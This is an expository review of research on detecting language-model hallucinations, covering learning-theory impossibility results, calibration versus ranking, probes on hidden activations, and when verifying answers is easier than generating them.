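
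After each example, the detector guesses whether G contains any false statements (hallucinations). It detects hallucinations in the limit if, after some finite number of examples, all its guesses are right. It doesn't have to identify when it has reached that point.

In the paper's example, the statements are whole numbers, and world i consists of the multiples of i. If the real world is the even numbers, a model that outputs multiples of 4 never hallucinates, but a model that outputs multiples of 3 does, because 3 is not even.

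A detector does exist for this list of worlds, contrary to what Karbasi and colleagues write. It finds the largest number that divides every example so far and guesses that the real world is the multiples of that number. After 12 and 20, the number is 4. After 6, it is 2, and no later example can change it, so the detector only has to look for odd numbers among the model's outputs.

No detector works for some other lists. Suppose one possible world contains every whole number, and each of the others leaves out exactly one. The language model outputs every number, so it hallucinates unless the real world is the complete one. An adversary, who chooses the order of the examples, holds back 1 and shows 2, 3, 4 and so on. These examples fit the world without 1, so a working detector must eventually report a hallucination. Once it does, the adversary shows 1, holds back the next number that hasn't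 appeared, and repeats the process.

If the detector ever stops reporting hallucinations, the adversary can withhold the current number forever, so the detector misses a real hallucination. If the reports never stop, every number eventually appears. The real world is then the complete one, and the detector has reported hallucinations infinitely often in a model that makes none. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) describes a similar strategy. The strategy works because the detector can't distinguish a true statement that hasn't appeared yet from a false one.

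The main theorem connects detection with language identification, an older problem in which a learner, the identifier, sees true statements and must eventually settle on which world in a list is the real one. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists for a list of worlds exactly when an identifier does. An identifier is easy to turn into a detector, which checks more and more of the model's outputs against the identifier's current guess at the real world.

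A learner can use a hallucination detector to identify the true world by testing each possible world as if it were a language model's output. It discards any world that lacks a true statement seen so far, and any world in which the detector reports a hallucination. It then guesses the first world left on the list. The examples eventually eliminate worlds that lack a truth, leaving the detector to eliminate those that contain every truth plus something false.

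In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly when identification is possible. Each world needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller world inside it contains in full (Li, Jiang and colleagues, *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, 2026). The number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because any world on that list that contains 6 also contains all its other multiples. The world of all whole numbers has no tell-tale if, for each number, the list also includes a world that leaves out only that number. The condition also fails for the list of all regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with fixed memory can recognise (*Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, 2026).

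In this theory, producing new true statements is easier than detecting errors. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that, if every world on the list is infinite, a generator can always learn to produce only new true statements. Generation is easier because a generator can stick to statements that there is good reason to trust, while a detector has to judge whatever the language model outputs.

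Labels remove the obstacle. If the detector eventually sees every possible statement marked true or false, it can flag the model once a statement marked false is one that the model can output. This method eventually catches every model that hallucinates, with no false alarms. But the detector relies on the labels and doesn't learn to recognise errors in general, and the theorem gives no limit on how long it could take for one of the model's false statements to be labelled.

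### How far the theorem applies to real models

The theorem is about whether a model can ever produce anything false. Current language models obviously can, and a user needs to know which answers are wrong. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines detection more practically, as judging one answer to one prompt. The theorem doesn't include prompts, although Karbasi and colleagues think it could be extended to do so.

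A detector can be right in the limit about any single statement in any world by calling the statement false until it appears among the examples, and true from then on. Such a detector is useless in practice because it rejects every truth it hasn't seen yet. The impossibility result therefore depends on judging infinitely many outputs at once. It doesn't limit how often a detector can be right about a new answer after a realistic amount of training.

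Karbasi and colleagues suggest a less strict goal of detecting whether the share of false outputs exceeds some threshold. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) similarly relaxed the rule for generators, allowing them to keep making errors forever at a limited rate. Some sets of worlds that were impossible to learn under the strict rule became possible to learn, even when the share of errors had to shrink to zero. But these sets are too large to arrange in a numbered list, so the result doesn't show what would happen for Karbasi's detectors.

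Other simplifications matter less. Karbasi and colleagues say that their results still hold if the examples arrive at random instead of in an adversary's order. Assuming unlimited computing time makes the negative result stronger and the positive result weaker, since a real detector would have less time.

The choice of possible worlds matters much more. Suppose every question has exactly one right answer, and every possible world answers every question. Two different worlds must then disagree on at least one question, so neither can contain the other. Angluin's condition therefore holds automatically, and true statements are enough. For example, someone who knows that Australia has only one capital and learns that it is Canberra can infer that Sydney isn't the capital, so the correct example also provides a negative one.

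Real training text contains many negative examples of this kind, as well as explicit ones such as corrections, lists of common mistakes and sentences that begin "It is a myth that". Human feedback in later training adds more labels. Karbasi and colleagues treat the first stage of training as a stream of correct statements only, which leaves out the negative examples in the text. Their negative result therefore seems most relevant where text shows what is true but rarely rules anything out.

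Real text is incomplete and contains unmarked errors. Li and colleagues show that even one error can make learning impossible. In their example, every possible world leaves out exactly one number. Error-free examples are enough to identify which world is real. But if one example may be false, a list of all the numbers fits every world equally well, so no learner can tell which one is real.

They also studied learners that receive pairs of statements, exactly one of which is true, without being told which. Two models that give opposite answers to a yes/no question produce such a pair. In the example with one missing number, every correct pair contains that number, so it stands out despite any finite number of bad pairs. In other cases, the pairs are less useful than plain true statements. If two possible worlds have no statements in common, an adversary can pair each truth from one with a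 truth from the other. Every pair then fits both worlds, so the learner can't tell which is real.

Another extension annotates the true statements. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) add a mark, or "colour", after every symbol in each string, a little like comments in computer code. They prove that a learner can then identify the real world from any numbered list of candidates, and that k + 1 colours are enough if the strings use k different symbols. Since a detector can use any identifier, the same marks would also make hallucination detection possible.

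The colours let the learner distinguish a world from any larger world that contains it. For each such pair, at least one string in the smaller world has different colours in the two worlds. When the learner sees that string with its colours from the smaller world, it can rule out the larger one without seeing a false statement. But whoever adds the colours has to know which world is real, and the learner has to know the colouring scheme for each world. The colours therefore carry outside information about the truth, even though they never mark anything as false.

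Unlike the theorem's detector, real detectors also have to judge unlabelled answers. Labels from one set of questions may not be enough for this. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors based on a model's internal activity don't carry over well to new kinds of data, and recommends testing every detector on a different dataset from the one used to train or tune it.

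## Signs of error inside a language model

Detectors that read a model's internal activity can use information that never appears in its answers. Researchers make three claims about this information. The weakest is that it is present, meaning that the activity differs measurably between right and wrong answers. A stronger claim is that the model can report it, for example by stating lower confidence in its wrong answers. The strongest is that the model uses it, for example by correcting a mistake unprompted. A model could have the information but be unable to report it, or report low confidence in an answer but leave the answer unchanged.

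### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, and a model can be well calibrated without telling right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose three models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. Model A gives 70% confidence for every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 300 wrong answers. Model B gives 95% for 500 answers, of which 475 are right, and 45% for the other 500, of which 225 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, and 275 of its 300 errors are in the low-confidence half. Model C gives 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one. It is far too confident in its wrong answers, but a cutoff between 98% and 99% would separate them all from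 the right ones.

| Model | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 points | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| C | 29 points | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence, here in bands of ten points. AUROC measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and it depends on both calibration and ranking. Lower is better, and stating 50% confidence every time would score 0.25.

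Calibration is the easier of the two to fix. With a few labelled answers, an engineer could learn that a 98% from model C means the answer is wrong. No such adjustment would help with model A, because it gives every answer the same number.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues found in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was badly calibrated on research mathematics but fairly good at ranking problems by its chance of solving them. They asked the model to choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to estimate its chance on each. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than if it had stated 50% every time. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.714, and it resolved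 four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. Nine successes are too few to measure ranking precisely.

### What models report about their own answers

Much of the work on self-reports goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They sampled an answer from a model, then asked the same model whether that answer was true or false. They used the probability it gave to "true" as a measure of its confidence. On trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks, answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers overall, and the advantage grew with model size.

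The method worked best when the prompt included 20 worked examples. Without examples, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Models of every size were also better at judging a smaller model's answers than a larger one's. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model has difficulty judging its own answers because many lie near the boundary of what it would rate as correct.

They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They created the training labels by marking 30 sampled answers to each question. Their largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. A predictor trained only on trivia scored 0.93 on arithmetic but 0.62 on grade-school word problems and 0.61 on completing stories. Adding arithmetic, programming and story completion to the training raised the score on word problems to 0.75.

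Those experiments mostly used base models, which have had only their initial training on text. The later training that turns a base model into a chatbot tends to worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of six openly available models on multiple-choice exam questions. The chat versions were about five points more accurate, but their average calibration error rose from 6 points to 22.

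Initial training rewards a model for matching the frequencies of words in text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that this should also calibrate the model on the meanings of its answers, provided that it can predict from the question alone which answers it is likely to give. Step-by-step reasoning can break this condition, because the model may be unable to predict where the reasoning will lead. Reinforcement learning instead rewards high-scoring answers, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to produce calibration. Scoring rules can make calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes a confident guess the better strategy.

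Raising a model's temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over the options, is an easy way to undo some of the damage. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected one chat model's calibration on three tests by raising its temperature to 2.5. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that this would not fix.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are also biased toward answers presented as their own, which matters for self-verification. Average confidence in the same answers was 16 to 27 points higher when they appeared as the model's reply than when they appeared as the user's suggestion, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore improved calibration without retraining.

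Newer models do not always report their confidence better. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score, 0.367, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103. Part of that gap may be due to differences in how often their answers were correct, which also affects the Brier score. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 scored better at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one.

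### Reading correctness from hidden activations

A model's reports might leave out information that it has. As the model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called hidden activations, which the next layer uses. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and predicts whether the answer is right. The simplest kind computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

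where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. To train the probe, researchers collect a model's answers, record the activations, mark each answer right or wrong, and adjust w and b until p predicts the marks. The language model itself does not change. They then test the probe on new questions.

Azaria and Mitchell used this approach in 2023, training a classifier on sentences marked true or false. Karbasi and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed detectors based on the model's output probabilities. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues used probes that could also predict types of error, such as whether a model's wrong answers to a question would vary or repeat. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Gekhman and colleagues in which a model could rank the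 correct answer highest internally yet consistently fail to produce it.

Reasoning models, which write long solutions before answering, often reach several intermediate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on the activations at the end of each intermediate answer. The table shows the AUROC for one eight-billion-parameter model. GSM8K has grade-school problems, MATH and AIME have competition problems, and KnowLogic has logic puzzles.

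| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but those trained on mathematics did little better than chance on logic puzzles. Calibration transferred less well than ranking. On MATH, the calibration error was 3 points for the probe trained on MATH and 19 for the one trained on logic.

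A probe can also predict errors without detecting any self-knowledge in the model. Hard questions produce more errors, so a probe that only recognised hard questions would still beat chance. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on a small model that runs its layers several times for each token. A probe predicted success on logic questions with an AUROC of 0.758 from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. On a second set of questions, the model's token probabilities and simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe did. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe still scored the right one higher 74% of the time, which difficulty can't explain. Another language model, trained to make the same prediction from the visible text, did about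 as well, so much of the signal was also available in that text.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues reached a similar result in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026). Their probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.81 whether solutions by two Qwen3 models were right. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as how often the model rechecked its work, scored 0.77 to 0.78.

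Even an AUROC of 0.81 is too low to justify revising every flagged answer from a strong model. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches 60% of errors also flags about 16% of right answers. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the model corrects half of the flagged errors and spoils 80% of the flagged right answers. Revising every flagged answer would then raise accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy was below about 70%. With an AUROC of 0.95, the limit would be about 95%. A stricter cutoff would spoil fewer right answers but miss more errors.

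Subhnil and colleagues also examined which errors the probe missed. They restarted wrong solutions from many intermediate points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. In some solutions, there was a single step after which the model could almost never do so. The probe for the larger model rated 81% of these solutions as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that were still recoverable at every point tested. No single probe located that step better than a rule based only on the solution's length. The labels for the step came from small numbers of restarts, so noise in them may have led the test to understate the probes' ability.

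### Whether the model uses the signal

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their model used the information their probe could read. They stopped the model's reasoning as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer at least an 85% chance of being right. This cut the text by 24% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 88.2% instead of 88.6%. They conclude that the model has information about correctness but doesn't use it efficiently. Alternatively, the model may have learned to keep checking because nothing in its training penalised the extra length.

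A more direct test is to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in *The Value Axis*. They started with 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant tries to guess a hidden rule for editing paragraphs, such as "include a dash", and the user replies only +1 or −1. Once the assistant has worked out the rule, each new paragraph first satisfies it at some point. They subtracted the model's average activations before that point from its average activations after it. They called the resulting direction the "value axis" and intended it to track whether the current approach is succeeding.

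The axis also worked on tasks outside the guessing game. On AIME problems, it separated answers the model would later call correct from the others, with an AUROC above 0.75. Its value dropped just before the model wrote words such as "Wait" and changed its approach. It was also higher, on average, for correct code than for versions with bugs. When Jiang and colleagues raised the value during reasoning, the model backtracked less and expressed more confidence. Lowering it made the model backtrack more. This is good evidence that the signal helps determine whether the model continues with its current approach.

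However, the signal follows the model's confidence, which can change for reasons unrelated to the truth. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", and the value of that word rose. When they asked a copy to use its preferred word in the names in a program, it wrote fewer explanatory comments, as it did when they raised the value directly. More backtracking helps only in the right places, and these experiments did not establish that it made the answers more accurate.

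Kirin's attempts to use a probe's signal to improve answers all failed. They included pushing the activations in the direction associated with success and giving the model more computation on questions the probe rated as hard. Using the probe to reject 30% of finished answers did raise accuracy on the rest by 4.2 points. The signal was good enough for choosing which answers to discard, which is one thing a training procedure needs, but it didn't help the model produce better ones.

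### Finding the signal without labels

Most of these probes were trained on labelled answers, so they show that an engineer with labels can read a signal from the model, but not that the model could find the signal unaided. Transfer between tasks partly answers this objection, because a probe trained on labelled easy problems might also work on harder, unlabelled ones. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that transfer works best when the new problems are similar to the old ones. The value axis needed no labels for mathematics or code, but it needed feedback in the guessing game.

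Burns and colleagues went further, with a method that trains a probe using no labels at all. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If a probe gives them probabilities p and q, the method looks for weights that make

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

as small as possible over many pairs. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which rules out answering 50% to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as showing that probes can classify statements as true or false without labels.

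The method's weakness is that other properties share this structure with truth. A probe that tracked what most people believe, or what a political party claims, would also give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. A probe that got every answer backwards would score as well as a perfect one, though one reliable label is enough to tell the two apart. Ruling out popular belief requires labels for questions that most people get wrong.

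Asking the model whether its answer is true and comparing repeated samples also require no labels. How well these methods work depends on the kind of error.

### Confident and stable mistakes

The hardest errors to detect are those a model makes confidently and repeats every time, because they resemble right answers in every signal considered so far. Current models still make many errors with high confidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave leading models from six companies questions about folders of financial documents. When the folders also held irrelevant documents, the models answered between 67.5% and 80.5% of the questions correctly, and Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether right or wrong. In a separate test on reading charts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98, but GPT-5.6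 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%.

A model can be confidently wrong even when it is able to give the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied three models with seven to nine billion parameters. They took trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then looked for other harmless prompts that led it to a wrong answer. The model was highly certain in 9% to 43% of these errors, depending on the model and the test. Adjusting the model's activations corrected up to 22% of errors where it had shown that it knew the answer, but less than 8% of those where it had not. The information was therefore present in at least some cases, even though the model had confidently stated something else.

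Tan and colleagues separated unstable errors from ones that a model repeated in all 15 samples, then compared several detectors on both kinds. The table gives the detectors' AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

| Detector | Needs labels | Unstable errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | No | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | No | 0.76 | 0.63 |
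| Variation in meaning across samples | No | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | Yes | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on science questions | Yes | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Science probe combined with a probe on a second model | Yes | 0.94 | 0.87 |

On unstable errors, comparing samples did almost as well as a probe trained with labels. On self-consistent errors, none of the label-free methods scored above 0.63. The probes also scored lower on these errors than on unstable ones, but they still did better than the label-free methods, so the activations contain some information about these errors that the model's samples and reports don't contain.

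The largest improvement in detecting self-consistent errors came from using a second model. Tan and colleagues ran the first model's answer through it, trained a probe on its activations and combined that probe's score with the score from a probe on the first model. In a test on answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the probe on a much larger second model reached an AUROC of 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with the first model's probe. Adding a second model less than half the size of the first still raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845. A small model can therefore help to check a larger one, probably because it doesn't make all the same mistakes.

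## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

A model that can't write a better answer when asked may still be able to pick the best of several it has written. Many plans for self-improvement rely on this, and the argument for them has three steps. The first is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. The second is that a model should therefore recognise right answers more reliably than it produces them. The third is that if the model writes many answers and keeps only those it judges right, the ones it keeps should be better on average. The third step follows mathematically from the second, but whether the first two hold depends on the task and the model.

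Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples. Solving a Sudoku or a crossword takes many attempts, but checking a finished one is trivial. Engineers need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

### What complexity theory says

A person checking a finished Sudoku only has to confirm that it keeps the printed numbers and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. Solving one can mean guessing, running into a contradiction and going back.

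NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Sudoku on grids of any size is among the hardest problems in NP, so a quick method of solving it would give a quick method for solving all the others. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The theory doesn't settle what a language model can do, because it is about the hardest puzzles as the grid grows without limit and implies nothing about a grid of fixed size. It also compares the best possible algorithms, while a model uses whatever procedures it learned in training. Freivalds's check for matrix multiplication is much faster than multiplying, but it doesn't help a model that checks a product by multiplying the matrices again.

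A model can also learn to check answers without learning to produce them. According to a theorem in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), training can turn a language model into an accurate verifier while raising its chance of producing a right answer by no more than a constant factor. A model that almost never finds a route visiting every point of a network once could therefore still learn to recognise one. Researchers have to measure whether a given model is better at checking than at solving.

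### Defining the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced the standard measure, the generation-verification gap. If f(y | x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to question x, the verifier's judgments change it to

f′(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(x, y),

where w is a weight that depends on the verifier's score. The simplest choice is a filter, with a weight of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. The gap is the average quality of answers drawn from f′ minus the average quality of answers drawn from f.

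Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time, and a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 24 of the 60 wrong ones. The filtered accuracy is 32/56, or 57.1%, so the gap is 17.1 points.

The relative gap is this gain divided by the largest possible gain. Here a perfect filter would add 60 points, so the relative gap is 17.1/60, or about 28.6%. Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each question and average the results.

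Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the verifier's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. In the example, this ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, which changes the odds from 40:60 to 80:60. If the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and the gap is zero, however strict the verifier is. The table shows the effect of the same verifier on generators of different accuracy.

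| Accuracy before | Accuracy after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 points | 9.1% |
| 40% | 57.1% | 17.1 points | 28.6% |
| 70% | 82.4% | 12.4 points | 41.2% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points | 47.4% |

Filtering tolerates false alarms better than revision does, because when the verifier rejects a right answer, the system only has to draw another sample. In the earlier revision example, a model that started at 90% accuracy became less accurate, even though its verifier raised fewer false alarms than this one.

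But a filter helps only on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Suppose the 40% generator always answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly and always gets the other 600 wrong. The gap is then zero even with a perfect verifier, because the model never gives both right and wrong answers to the same question.

### The first measurements

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. For each question, they sampled 128 answers from a model, which then judged each answer once. They tried three ways of judging. In multiple choice, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In chain-of-thought verification, the model explained its judgment and then gave either a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a tournament, the model compared answers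 in pairs and the winners advanced.

The table shows the results for Qwen-1.5 on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, where the filter kept answers that scored at least 8 out of 10.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 points | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 points | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 points | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 points | 5.5% |
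| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 points | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 points | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 points | 15.0% |

They conclude that the smallest models can't improve themselves, and that with a suitable judging method, the relative gap rises with pretraining compute. Exceptions in their results weaken both conclusions. Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters gained 4.6 points with one multiple-choice cutoff and lost 6.6 with another. The relative gap also rises with accuracy when the verifier stays the same, as in the worked example, so its growth doesn't prove that larger models are better judges. The absolute gap hardly changed between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters.

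When Song and colleagues used different models as generator and verifier, the gap was larger for stronger verifiers and smaller for stronger generators, whose mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Combining methods also helped. For the largest Qwen-2 model, each method alone gained 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only answers that passed three checks gained 3.7.

Most models couldn't check a finished Sudoku grid well enough to gain anything, even though the puzzles had only four rows and four columns. The argument from complexity theory would predict a large gap for every model. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters was an exception, solving 8.8% of the puzzles and gaining 17 points from filtering. Checking was still too hard for the smaller models, perhaps because their training text contained far more checking of arithmetic than of Sudoku grids.

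Song and colleagues also trained models on the answers that passed the filter and repeated the process. On GSM8K, the gap fell to almost zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some of the increase in accuracy came from learning the required answer format. The models' answers also became less varied. After training, a small set of samples was more likely than before to include a right answer, but a large set was less likely to. This loss didn't occur when the researchers filtered with the true labels, which suggests it came from wrong answers the verifier had accepted.

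### Recalling a fact and recognising it

Checking a factual answer seems to require the same knowledge as producing it. Song and colleagues found almost no gap on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The models answered between 6% and 46% correctly, and filtering never raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point.

In apparent contrast, Kadavath and colleagues found that models could tell which of their trivia answers were likely to be right. They compared answers to different questions, so a model could do well just by recognising which questions were hard for it. That wouldn't help it choose between different answers to the same question, which is what Song and colleagues tested. Song and colleagues also report only multiple-choice judgments for this test, so another method might have found a gap.

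Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how the two abilities develop by teaching models 150 invented facts, which the models couldn't have learned earlier. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences stating each fact and trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences. As training went on, they tested whether the models could produce each fact, accept a correct statement of it and reject a false one. The training data didn't include the test questions.

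In all eight models, verification improved before generation. For a while, a model could reliably recognise a fact that it could hardly ever produce. Generation then caught up in most models. When the researchers later trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

Changing a fact had the opposite effect. After training on sentences with a new answer, the models produced it instead of the old one, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both. Nothing in the training text indicated that the old answer was now wrong. A filter based on these judgments would let outdated answers through.

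Davidson and colleagues then tested commercial models on S&P 500 closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They made false statements by slightly altering correct ones, for example by changing a basketball score by up to ten points. The table gives averages over the three subjects at the low reasoning setting. The last column is the share of correct statements accepted divided by the share of false ones accepted.

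| Model | Produces the fact | Accepts the correct statement | Rejects the false one | Ratio of acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 3.6 |

These percentages make checking look easier than it is, because guessing "true" or "false" at random would be right half the time, while a random guess at a basketball score would almost always be wrong. The ratio of how often a model accepts correct statements to how often it accepts false ones is more informative. By that measure, all four models could tell the facts from the altered versions, but GPT-5.4 mini only barely. Raising its reasoning to the medium setting hardly helped. It accepted 91% of correct statements instead of 71%, but also 57% of false ones instead of 46%, so the ratio rose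 only from 1.5 to 1.6.

When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask the model to check each claim. If the two judgments are independent, the model will accept only the right claim 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

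A model's own wrong answers may be much harder to reject than these altered scores, because the model already finds its own answers plausible. Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether models could improve by choosing among their own answers, so their results don't contradict those of Song and colleagues. Davidson's group suggests that the earlier study found no gap because the models had seen the facts often enough to produce them as well as they could check them. That can't be true of most of the questions, since the models got more than half of them wrong. It seems more likely that the models knew some of the facts well and had never learned the others, and filtering wouldn't help in either case.

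### Which tasks reward checking

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine tests. For each pair of solver and verifier, it calculated the verifier gain, which is the share of answers accepted by the verifier that are right minus the solver's accuracy. Gains were larger on competition and grade-school mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions. They were smaller on science, social science and commonsense questions, where checking requires much the same knowledge as answering.

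Their measure pools all the questions, so a verifier gets some credit for rejecting answers to hard questions. In the earlier case of a model that always gets 400 questions right and 600 wrong, the verifier gain could be 17.1 points, even though sampling again would never turn a wrong answer into a right one. Lu and colleagues therefore also had solvers produce new answers until the verifier accepted one, with a limit of ten attempts. Solver-verifier pairs with a higher verifier gain tended to improve more.

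The most capable reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate round of checking their own work. This reverses the trend that Song and colleagues found in older base models. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The phrases don't prove that any useful checking took place, but the explanation makes sense, because a model that has already checked its work has less to gain from checking it again.

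Stronger models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Gains were larger when they checked answers from other model families, but these gains shrank as the solver's answers became more similar to the verifier's own. So even when checking is easier than solving, a model may gain little from checking its own answers if it makes the same mistakes in both.

### A theorem linking the two kinds of error

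Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that generating valid statements is, in one sense, harder than classifying statements as valid or invalid. To avoid errors, a generator must implicitly decide whether each possible output is valid.

The theorem uses a yes/no test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test. It counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong statements. If V is the number of valid statements, then

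generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Initial training tends to make δ small.

The proof adds up two kinds of mistakes. Suppose the model accepts a tenth of all wrong statements. Each accepted statement has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least a tenth of the model's output. Suppose it also rejects a tenth of the valid statements in the test. A tenth of the training text is then below the cutoff, and a well-calibrated model must put about a tenth of its probability there too. The valid statements below the cutoff have a total probability of at most V/E, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest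 of that tenth must go to wrong statements that the model rejects, so it doesn't overlap with the probability of the wrong statements it accepts.

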